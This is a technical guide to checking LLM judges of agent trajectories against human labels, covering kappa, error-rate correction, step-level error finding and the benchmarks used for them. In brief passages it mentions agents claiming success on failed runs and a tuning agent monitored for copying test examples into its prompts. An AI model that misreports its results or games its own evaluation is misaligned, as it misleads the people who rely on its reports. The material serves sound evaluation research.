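Rosset developed the Universal Verifier's prompts over three weeks and 32 experiments, comparing the results with people's labels each time. Rosset and colleagues then had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, attempt the same work. They removed all the prompts but kept the surrounding code, and gave the agent their general design principles. The agent repeatedly edited the prompts and ran the judge on 140 labelled runs, trying to raise Cohen's kappa. The system undid any change that increased the false positive rate, and a second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples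 into the prompts.

It took about a day, or 5% of the time the human had spent. Kappa levelled off at around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human's version. The study describes this as roughly 70% of expert quality, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of 0.7.

The automated agent mostly adjusted thresholds and tightened the wording to fix individual failures, and it didn't find the larger changes that had helped most. For example, the human noticed that the judge was failing runs over trivial points, such as an unsupported but harmless remark that most courses on Coursera can be taken for free. This led to a general rule that the judge should separate minor faults from critical ones. The experiment probably overstates what the automated agent could have done from scratch, because it had the design principles and the code, which already contained many of the human's decisions.

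The agent did better when it started from the human's finished prompts, and its best version scored higher than the human's. Its most effective change was to show the rubric score to the part of the judge that decides the outcome. If the agent under test had earned at least 95% of the points, the judge had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. The model also overlooked rules in its very long prompt, so another change required the judge to name certain rules and report that it had checked them.

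These gains were hard to distinguish from chance. With identical prompts, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 from one attempt to the next. The system rejected one set of edits because kappa had fallen. A repeat with no changes then showed how much the score varied, and the system accepted the same edits two attempts after rejecting them. The agent also used the same 140 runs to choose its changes and to measure their effect, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new runs.

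## How to validate a judge against people

Anyone who uses a trajectory judge needs to know how often it is wrong and in which direction. Evaluators usually find out by having people label some of the same runs:

1. Sample runs from every agent the judge will score, covering easy and hard tasks and short and long runs. Choose at random within these groups, not by the judge's verdict.
2. Write down what counts as success. Have at least two people label each run without seeing the judge's verdict or reasoning.
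3. Measure how often these people agree before they discuss their differences and settle on a final label.
4. Develop the judge on some of the labelled runs and keep the rest for a final test. Divide them by task, so that no task appears in both sets.
5. Report the false positive rate and the false negative rate separately, with the number of runs behind each.
6. Repeat the test on new runs when the agents, the tasks, the judge's prompt or the model behind it changes.

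An agent's account of its work can sway a judge, so the sample should contain many failed runs in which the agent claims success.

Step 3 shows how clear the standard is. If two careful people agree on only 80% of runs, a judge is unlikely to match either of them much more often than that.

### Kappa and the two error rates

Suppose a person and a judge label the same 100 runs:

| | Person: success | Person: failure | Total |
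|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Judge: failure | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 runs, or 0.75. Some of this agreement would happen by luck. If the judge passed 55% of runs at random and the person passed 50% at random, both would pass 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the runs and both would fail 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, so they would agree on 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judge achieves:

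kappa = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

The false positive rate is 15/50, or 0.30, because the judge passed 15 of the 50 runs that the person failed. The false negative rate is 10/50, or 0.20.

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is misleading when most runs succeed. If 90 of 100 runs succeed, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time, although it never detects a failure. Its kappa is 0 and its false positive rate is 100%. With the same error rates, the judge in the table would pass 72 of the 90 successes and three of the ten failures. Its accuracy would be 79%, well below that of the judge that passes everything.

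Kappa also depends on the mix of successful and failed runs. For the judge in the table, kappa would fall from 0.50 to 0.30 on this second sample, although the judge is no worse. Precision, the share of runs the judge passed that really succeeded, would rise from 73% to 96%. Error rates don't depend on the share of successes in this way, so they are easier to compare between studies.

### Web agents: AgentRewardBench

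The 2025 benchmark from Lù and colleagues is a useful starting point because it covers four agents and five sets of web tasks. Six experts labelled the runs. A second expert labelled one agent's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first expert on 89.3% of them. WebArena tests agents on copies of shopping, forum and other sites. The benchmark has 51 tasks for developing judges and 300 for testing them.

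The best judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, meaning that about 30% of the runs it passed were failures. Precision was low partly because most runs failed. Experts passed 356 of the 1,302 runs, or 27%. If the share was the same in the test set, this judge passed only about 14% of the failed runs and rejected 17% of the successes.

Its mistakes were uneven, however. These are the success rates on WebArena:

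| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | WebArena's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge and the rules both gave Qwen a higher success rate than GPT-4o, while the experts put Qwen nine percentage points behind. The percentages imply about 78 runs per agent, so the judge put Qwen ahead by only two runs. But the judge counted 15 more successes than the experts did for Qwen (41 versus 26) and only six more for GPT-4o (39 versus 33).

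The rules were too strict. One task asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. Its rule accepted only the park's name by itself, so it rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park. Across the benchmark, the rules recognised 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful.

### Web agents: CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested their Universal Verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. Microsoft's own experts labelled 140 runs. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, on tasks from Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people per run. The benchmark, CUAVerifierBench, contains both sets. The table shows how well each judge predicted people's labels for the outcome:

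| Judge and model | 140 runs: kappa | False positives | False negatives | 106 runs: kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
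| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Giving the two older judges the same model it uses made them stricter, which reduced false positives but increased false negatives. WebJudge's kappa even fell on the 140 runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not its model.

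Neither set of labels provides an unbiased test, however. Rosset and colleagues developed the Universal Verifier on the 140 runs, so the results on them probably overstate its performance. The Browserbase annotators first labelled their runs without seeing the verifier's verdicts, although they saw the rubrics it had written. They then read its scores and reasoning and could change their labels. The figures in the table use the final labels.

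Against the blind labels, the Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two people, and its false negative rate was 0.62. After annotators had read its reasoning, kappa rose to 0.63 and the false negative rate fell to 0.35 (these figures come from a different run of the judge than those in the table). The study's claim that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other therefore holds only for people who have read the judge's reasoning.

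The annotators may have been right to change their minds. They changed 34 outcome labels, or 16.6%, and 31 of these went from success to failure. One annotator had passed a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters, then noticed a cheaper car in the results. The same annotator had accepted a list of services at a parcel shop because it sounded plausible, although no screenshot showed them. These look like genuine corrections. But annotators could also have abandoned correct labels because they found an explanation persuasive, and the study has no third group of annotators to settle which happened more often. An evaluator who uses a judge's reasoning in this way should keep the blind labels, publish both results and have someone new check the changed labels against the evidence.

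Agreement between the two people rose from 79.6% to 82.5% after they read the judge's reasoning, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Both had now marked more runs as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%, calculated from these figures.

People agreed less about the process than about the outcome. Their blind kappa was 0.45 when they judged whether the agent had worked well, and 0.36 when the study instead converted their rubric scores into passes and failures at a threshold of 0.8. Validating process scores requires more labels and a more detailed standard than validating outcomes.

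### When the labels are in dispute

An expert from the Rosset team re-examined 30 of AgentRewardBench's "success" labels and disputed eight (27%). In one disputed run, the agent had to open the listing whose image was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

With only 30 runs, the 95% interval for the disputed share is about 14% to 44%. The expert reviewed only runs labeled "success", so nobody knows how many "failure" labels the expert would have reversed. The expert also applied the Rosset team's guidelines, which the original annotators had never seen.

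Still, if the expert is right about the disputed 27% of successes, a perfect judge would appear to have a false negative rate of 27%. Overly strict labels elsewhere could likewise explain part of the low precision that Lù and colleagues reported. When a judge and a label disagree, someone should recheck the run before counting it as the judge's error. They should also recheck some runs where the two agree, because otherwise every correction moves the labels towards the judge.

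### Phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students label 931 runs by four Android agents. Two to four students labelled each run, and pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average. The researchers tested six kinds of judge, each with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Accuracy is a fair measure here because successes and failures were nearly balanced, with 53% of the runs succeeding.

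The best result came from a simple judge that reads the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run, with Gemini 3 Flash as its model. None of the more elaborate judges was significantly more accurate than the simple one with any model. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower and used 20 times as many tokens. When Wang and colleagues excluded the two weakest designs, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the design only 11%.

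This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that design matters more than the model, though Wang and colleagues did not test the Universal Verifier and the other study had no equally good simple judge. An evaluator can settle the question for a particular set of runs by trying a simple judge first and adding steps only if they reduce its errors on labelled runs.

The models also made opposite kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judge designs got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, 30 of these 48 runs were successes that the judges rejected, often because the last screenshot no longer showed what the agent had done earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges passed, for example when the agent ignored a word like "nearest". An evaluator who combines judges' votes can be stricter or more lenient by changing how many votes a run needs. With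 GPT-5 mini, accepting a run when three of the six judges passed it gave 90.0% precision and caught 93.3% of successes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but caught only 67.4% of successes.

Across the 30 combinations of design and model, the correlation with correct ranking of the agents was 0.89 for a judge's accuracy and zero for its precision. A judge can reach high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, which is unfair to agents whose successes look less obvious.

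Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, compared six models as judges of 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated iPhone:

| Judge | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.4 did much worse than its smaller version. It passed only one failed run but rejected 27 successful ones. The published figures imply that people passed 52 runs, so GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of them. A more capable model is not automatically a better judge, at least with a prompt written for another model.

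The benchmark's judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, did less well on other agents. Kappa was 0.60 on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini itself and 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash, although each figure comes from only 32 runs. All three of its mistakes on single-app tasks were runs it wrongly passed, while all five on tasks across several apps were runs it wrongly failed.

Neither phone study found that judges favored agents from their own model family. Gemini passed runs by OpenAI's agents slightly more often than OpenAI's model did, and the Qwen judge in the Android study was harsher on failed runs by the Qwen agents.

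Agreement can be much higher when the standard is precise. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a specific rubric for each task, the simulated user's profile and any hidden details, such as the time the user wanted a table. In 97 of 100 runs, Claude agreed with people on whether the agent had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.94. The study used the same iPhone simulator as iOSWorld, but the tasks, rubrics and judge were all different, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the higher agreement.

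### Correcting the success rate

Once an evaluator knows both error rates, simple algebra can correct the success rate that the judge reports. The judge passes two groups of runs: real successes that it recognises and real failures that it misses. With FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate,

observed = true × (1 − FNR) + (1 − true) × FPR

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

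observed − FPR = true × (1 − FNR − FPR)

and so

true = (observed − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here is what two judges would report, using the error rates from the 140 Microsoft runs:

| Judge | True rate of 30% appears as | True rate of 50% appears as |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o (FPR 0.45, FNR 0.24) | 54% | 61% |
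| Universal Verifier (FPR 0.01, FNR 0.32) | 21% | 35% |

WebVoyager's judge makes both agents look better than they are, and the Universal Verifier makes both look worse. Both judges also shrink the real 20-point gap between the agents, multiplying it by 1 − FNR − FPR. The measured gap is about 6 points with WebVoyager's judge and 13 with the Universal Verifier.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that an imperfect judge overestimates the success rates of weak agents and underestimates those of strong ones. The switch happens at a true success rate of FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 65% for WebVoyager's judge and 3% for the Universal Verifier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the same algebra applies to win rates calculated from a judge's choices between two answers.

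To test whether an agent is good enough, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the highest acceptable failure rate into the share of runs the judge would flag at that rate. Suppose a company accepts at most 10% failures, and its judge flags 80% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones. If an agent fails exactly 10% of the time, the judge would flag 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5% of its runs. The company should therefore compare the share of runs flagged with 12.5%, not 10%, and leave a margin for chance.

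### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Suppose an evaluator takes the judge from the 100-run example (FPR 0.30, FNR 0.20) and applies it to 1,000 new runs, of which it passes 45%. Ignoring the judge's errors, the 95% interval would be 42% to 48%. The corrected rate is (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 30%, well outside that interval. Its standard error is approximately

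√[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + true² × FNR × (1 − FNR) / m₁] / (1 − FNR − FPR)

where n is the number of runs the judge scored, m₀ the number of failures people labelled and m₁ the number of successes they labelled. In this example it is

√(0.00025 + 0.00206 + 0.00029) / 0.50 ≈ 0.10

so the interval is about 20 points either way. Lee and colleagues add a small-sample adjustment, which gives 8% to 49%.

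Most of this uncertainty comes from the second term, the 50 labelled failures. Letting the judge score a million runs instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only from 20 points to 19. Labelling 150 more failures would narrow it to 13. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, estimating which error rate contributes more uncertainty, and focusing the remaining labelling on that one.

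If people labelled 100 randomly chosen new runs without using the judge, the interval would be about nine points either way, less than half as wide as with the corrected judge. A judge this inaccurate is worth correcting only if the evaluator can reuse the same 100 labels for many agents.

### When the correction fails

Reusing the labels is valid only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they often don't. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% on the runs people labelled. A new agent has a true success rate of 60%, but its runs are long, and the judge rejects half of the successes in long runs. The judge passes 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 34% of its runs. The corrected rate is (0.34 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20), which is still about 34%. An older agent with ordinary runs and a true success rate of 50% would get a corrected rate of 50%, so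 the correction ranks the better agent lower.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench that found this pattern in real runs. The GPT-4o judge recognised 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 36% among the longest third. When the analysts corrected each agent's success rate using the judge's error rates on the other agents, the corrected rates had errors ranging from −19 to +10 percentage points. Length may not be the cause, since long runs also tend to involve harder tasks.

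Fara-7B provides another example. On 594 WebVoyager tasks, WebVoyager's own GPT-4o judge gave it a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. If the error rates were right for these tasks, correcting both figures would give the same answer:

| Source of the error rates | WebVoyager's judge, corrected | Universal Verifier, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 140 runs | 95% | 55% |
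| Browserbase's 106 runs | 52% | 49% |

The two corrected figures are 40 points apart with the first set of error rates but nearly equal with the second. This near match is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because the 106 runs involved different tasks and their annotators had read the Universal Verifier's reasoning.

The correction also becomes unstable when the two error rates add up to nearly 1. WebVoyager's judge has 1 − FNR − FPR = 0.31, so each percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes about three in the corrected rate. If this judge passed 40% of an agent's runs, the corrected rate would be negative, a sign that the error rates don't fit those runs. Even a perfect correction fixes only the overall rate and doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

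### Labelling a random sample of the new runs

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people label a random sample of each agent's own runs, which avoids assuming that the judge's error rates carry over from one agent to another. The simplest version of the method uses these labels to estimate how many of the runs the judge passed, and how many of those it failed, actually succeeded.

Take the 1,000 runs again, of which the judge passed 450. People label 100 at random. Of these, the judge had passed 45, and 24 really succeeded. It had failed the other 55, and six of them really succeeded. The estimate is

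0.45 × (24 / 45) + 0.55 × (6 / 55) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

The 95% interval is about eight points either way, compared with nine for the labels alone, so this judge adds little precision. A better judge, with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, would narrow the interval to about five points either way with the same 100 labels.

In simulations with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that the ordinary correction had a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Random checks kept the bias below 0.3 points. They also warn against checking the interval after every label and stopping once it looks decisive. When they checked ordinary 95% intervals after every label, all the intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of simulations. Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing the number of labels in advance or using intervals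 designed for repeated checking, which are wider.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with human preferences between chatbots. With 10% of the data labelled, the ordinary correction produced 90% intervals between 0.76 and 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the judge's average by its average error on the labelled examples, narrowed them to between 0.35 and 0.44.

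Lee and colleagues defend the ordinary correction because it still works when the share of successes differs between the new runs and the labelled ones, while prediction-powered inference can then be biased. Prediction-powered inference and similar methods are more precise and need fewer assumptions when the labelled runs are a random sample of the current runs. If the labels come from an earlier evaluation, only the ordinary correction is available, and the evaluator has to argue that the judge makes the same mistakes as before.

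### Does checking the judge ever end?

One objection to validating a judge against people is that it only moves the problem. The human labels need checking too, and the work has to be repeated for every new agent or model.

Adding more judges doesn't solve this, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges that graded text, not trajectories. When a specialised judging model called the Decider was confidently wrong, a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases. One method estimates a success rate from three judges with no human labels, but it assumes that their errors are unrelated. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, its average error grew from 0.9 points to 3.4 as the judges' errors became more alike. Having people check 10% of the runs kept the error at or below one point.

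In practice, people are the final check, and their work is limited. If a run takes ten minutes to label, two people can each label the same 100 runs in about 17 hours, whether the agent made 1,000 runs or a million. They don't have to be infallible. Comparing their labels measures how consistent they are, and they can settle many disagreements by opening the file or database that the agent was supposed to change. Repeating the work for each new agent takes time, but much less than labelling every run.

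The objection is strongest when people can't reliably tell whether an agent succeeded, for example when a repair to a large program may have introduced a subtle security flaw. Two reviewers may then agree because both missed the same problem, and neither kappa nor a larger sample would reveal the error. An evaluator can test the reviewers by planting known flaws in some of the runs and counting how many the reviewers find.

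## Scoring steps and finding the first error

A verdict that a run failed doesn't tell a developer what to fix. The developer also needs to know where the run went wrong, which can mean any of three things:

- whether each step was useful
- which step first went wrong
- which step made failure unavoidable.

Suppose a customer of the invented airline asks to move a booking on 4 May to an afternoon flight on the same day, and the agent searches the wrong date:

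| Step | What the agent did | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the booking: flight 118 on 4 May | Yes |
| 2 | Searched for afternoon flights on 5 May and found flight 164, for $45 more | No |
| 3 | Fetched the policy, which allows one change per ticket and no reversals | Yes |
| 4 | Offered the customer flight 164 at 15:40 for $45, without giving the date, and got a yes | No |
| 5 | Moved the booking to flight 164 on 5 May | No |
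| 6 | Told the customer that the change was complete | No |

The first error is at step 2. It does no harm yet, because a search changes nothing and the agent could still notice the date and search again. Failure becomes unavoidable at step 5, when the agent uses up the only change the ticket allows.

A developer given step 2 as the answer might improve how the agent fills in dates, while one given step 5 might add a check before the write that compares the new flight's date with the customer's request. That check would also catch wrong dates that arise in other ways. A developer who knew only that two of the six steps were useful couldn't have chosen either repair.

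### Labelling every step

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted 200 tasks from τ²-Bench, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and two sets of research questions, HotpotQA and GAIA. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool calls, and gets one of three labels:

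- **+1** if it is correct and moves the task forward
- **0** if it is reasonable but makes little difference, such as opening a valid link that returns an error
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool response, breaking the policy or repeating a failed call unchanged.

Every later step that depends on an error also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. In the example, steps 4 to 6 would get −1 because they rely on the wrong search, while fetching the policy would still get +1.

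Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.77). They could see labels suggested by three models, which may have made their own labels more alike. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without these suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges, including these:

| Judge | Step labels correct | First error correct |
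|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Based on the published share of each label, a judge that called every step correct would score about 63%. Llama scored below that and Qwen only slightly above it. First-error scoring is also lenient toward judges that overlook errors, since they get full credit for every run without errors. On the longest quarter of runs, the judges' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

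Neutral steps were the hardest to label, because their value often depends on what happens later. When the airline agent searches for flights from a second airport, the search is useful if it rules out a cheaper option, neutral if the result makes no difference, and wrong if the agent has already made the same search and learned nothing. Judges tended to call neutral steps useful. Only about 5% of steps were neutral, so a judge can mislabel nearly all of them and still score well overall.

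The judges' instructions don't fully settle such cases. The judge must use only what the agent knew at the time, but may give a 0 to an incorrect statement that nothing later relies on. The same false remark could therefore get 0 in one run and −1 in another, depending on what the agent did afterwards. An evaluator can avoid this by labelling the mistake itself and recording separately whether a later step relied on it.

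The share of correct steps is a poor way to rank agents. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and had fewer chances to make further errors. Run D in the first section also gave up early, looking up the booking and then wrongly refusing the change. Half of its steps were correct, compared with a third for the agent that booked the wrong date.

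Step labels are more useful for choosing between runs of the same task. Fan and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight runs for each of 53 GAIA questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning picked a run with the right answer for 30 questions (56.6%) when it used only its verdicts on the outcome, and for 34 (64.2%) when it also used its step labels. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only four questions. Developers also use step labels in training, which a later section covers.

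### Measuring progress through subgoals

An agent that operates a computer may take hundreds of steps, and many single clicks mean little by themselves. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each of 305 tasks into subgoals, about nine on average, that the agent must complete in order. An agent that gets stuck at the ninth subgoal scores higher than one that gets stuck at the first, even though neither finishes the task.

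People spent more than 5,000 hours on the benchmark's 67,264 labels. For each step, they recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with a second person who labelled the runs independently:

| Decision | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
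|---|---|---|
| Step: which subgoal it targets | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Step: whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step: whether it makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step: whether it completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Subgoal: whether the agent ever completed it | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Task: share of subgoals completed | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The four step scores are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight even if one is rare. The subgoal score is the percentage of correct verdicts, and the task score is 100 minus the average error in percentage points. Each step decision after the first counts only where the judge got the previous one right, so the 94.3 for completion leaves out steps it had already misjudged.

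The judge is therefore good at estimating how far an agent got, but much worse at identifying which steps helped. It was especially bad at recognising infeasible subgoals. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, but the judge did so in only 5.1%. With reasoning switched off, the judge's figure rose to 9.7%, so reasoning made it less likely to mark a subgoal as infeasible. Some cases are hard for people too, because a missing menu option may be in an unopened submenu.

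Scoring subgoals can reveal differences between agents with similar success rates. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 76.4% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 75.7%. But Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on each infeasible subgoal it attempted, while Opus 5 spent 9.5. Opus 5 also wasted steps in one run, where it completed all the subgoals but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

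Wang and colleagues also compare how often each agent's clicks, key presses and scrolling made progress. Those comparisons depend on the judge's progress labels, so small differences between agents deserve little weight.

### Searching for the critical failure

Failed runs often contain several mistakes. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found 295 mistakes in 44 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that searches the web and reads files. They try to identify a run's critical failure, which they define as its first unrecoverable mistake.

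At step 3 of one run, the web agent couldn't access the documents it needed, and an earlier dataset lists this as the decisive error. But the agent in charge later handed the work to a file-reading agent, which had access to a downloaded paper. At step 33, the file-reading agent tried to open the paper at an invented address, and the run never recovered. Barke and colleagues instead label step 33 as critical.

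"Unrecoverable" is ambiguous here, because the agent could presumably have gone back and opened the right file. The annotators were told to find the earliest failure from which the agent *does not* recover, which may be one it could have recovered from. In the airline example, the agent never corrects its search, so annotators following this rule would choose step 2, although failure became unavoidable only at step 5. To find the step that made failure unavoidable in a real run, an evaluator would have to restart the agent from successive steps and see whether it could still succeed.

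AgentRx searches for the critical failure in four stages:

1. It converts the record of the run into a standard format.
2. It writes constraints based on the tool definitions, the policy if there is one, and the run so far. Each constraint specifies when it applies and what must then be true.
3. It checks every step against the constraints, using code where possible and a model otherwise, and logs each violation with the evidence.
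4. A judge reads the run, the log and a checklist of nine kinds of failure, then chooses the critical step and its cause.

For example, when a shop agent reports that 11 T-shirt options are available, a constraint checks the number by counting the options in the tool response. The judge can disregard violations in the log, since some are harmless and some constraints are wrong.

The benchmark has 170 failed runs, which took people 20 to 24 minutes each to label. This is how often GPT-5 chose exactly the right step, with and without the violation log and checklist:

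| Source of the runs | Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | With log and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 39.3% |
| Flash (diagnoses cloud faults) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over an earlier method, using whichever version of AgentRx did best on each set of runs. But the version in the table scored only zero to ten percentage points higher than the same judge working alone. On the long Magentic-One runs, it also reduced the average distance between the chosen step and the right one from 22.5 steps to 12.4.

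A judge reading the log can mistake a conspicuous later symptom for the first error. In another Magentic-One run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF, and much later a safety filter blocked it. AgentRx attributed the failure to the filter. In 13 of the 39 τ-bench runs, the agent failed because it lacked information it needed, such as which version of an item the customer wanted, and either went ahead without it or failed to ask for it. This was the most common cause of failure in those runs, and AgentRx never identified it correctly.

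### Separate judges for goals, plans and actions

A developer may want to know about every mistake, including those the agent recovered from. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find them, using 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors. Most of the runs answer GAIA questions, and the rest are software repairs from SWE-bench. Each error is labeled with a category and a location, which is the "span" (one recorded unit of activity, such as a model call or tool call) where it occurred. When the benchmark appeared, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the category and the location right only 11% of the time.

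*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents the goal-plan-action framework, which divides evaluation among specialised judges. One checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal. Others check whether its plan was good, whether it followed the plan, whether each step was consistent with earlier ones and whether it wasted effort. Two more check its choice of tools and the calls it made.

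Jia and colleagues, mostly at the data company Snowflake, used about half of TRAIL's GAIA runs to adjust the judges' prompts, then tested the judges on the other 59, which contained 281 errors. Together the judges found 267 of the errors (95%) and gave the right location for 241 (86%). A single judge with TRAIL's prompt found 154 and gave the right location for 138.

Some judges were much better at detecting an error than at locating it. The tool-calling judge detected 97% of the errors in its area but located only 41%. The plan-quality judge was the least reliable, detecting 10 of the 15 errors in its area. In SSCBench, which the next section covers, automated analysis also detects that an agent relied on a fault more often than it locates the fault.

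These results don't show how often the judges raise false alarms. The study reports precision, but the figures match a calculation over only the 281 known errors, in which a "false positive" is an error that a different judge was meant to catch. Under that calculation, a judge that also flagged hundreds of correct steps would score just as well. With several judges reading every run, false alarms could take up much of a developer's time.

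Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, measured the share of flagged spans that contained an error. Their framework, a product of the company Deepchecks, judges each span separately and then assesses the whole run. With GPT-5.4, 82% of the spans it flagged in the GAIA runs and 86% in the software repairs contained an error. When GPT-5.4 read the whole run in one call, the figures were 29% and 7%.

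By this measure, choosing spans at random would score about 29% across the benchmark, since 575 of its 1,987 spans contain an error. A single call therefore located errors no better than chance, and judging spans separately clearly helped. But a judge could score well by flagging only the obvious errors, so a developer would also need to know the share of known errors it found. Neither study gives both figures for locating errors.

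### Raising an alarm during a run

If a judge finds an error only after the run, it is too late to save the customer's booking. A judge can instead score the agent after every step and stop it when the score is low, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a successful run has a 5% chance of a misleadingly low score at each of 20 steps, and these errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

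This problem remains even when the scores are accurate probabilities. In an example adapted from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), a judge gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and another 1,000 runs a 50% chance, and is exactly right about both groups. A rule that stops every run with less than a 1% chance would stop the whole first group, including 495 runs that would have succeeded. The second group has 500 successful runs, so the rule stops about half of all successful runs.

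E-valuator turns the scores into a statistical test. After step t, it calculates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones:

M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t)

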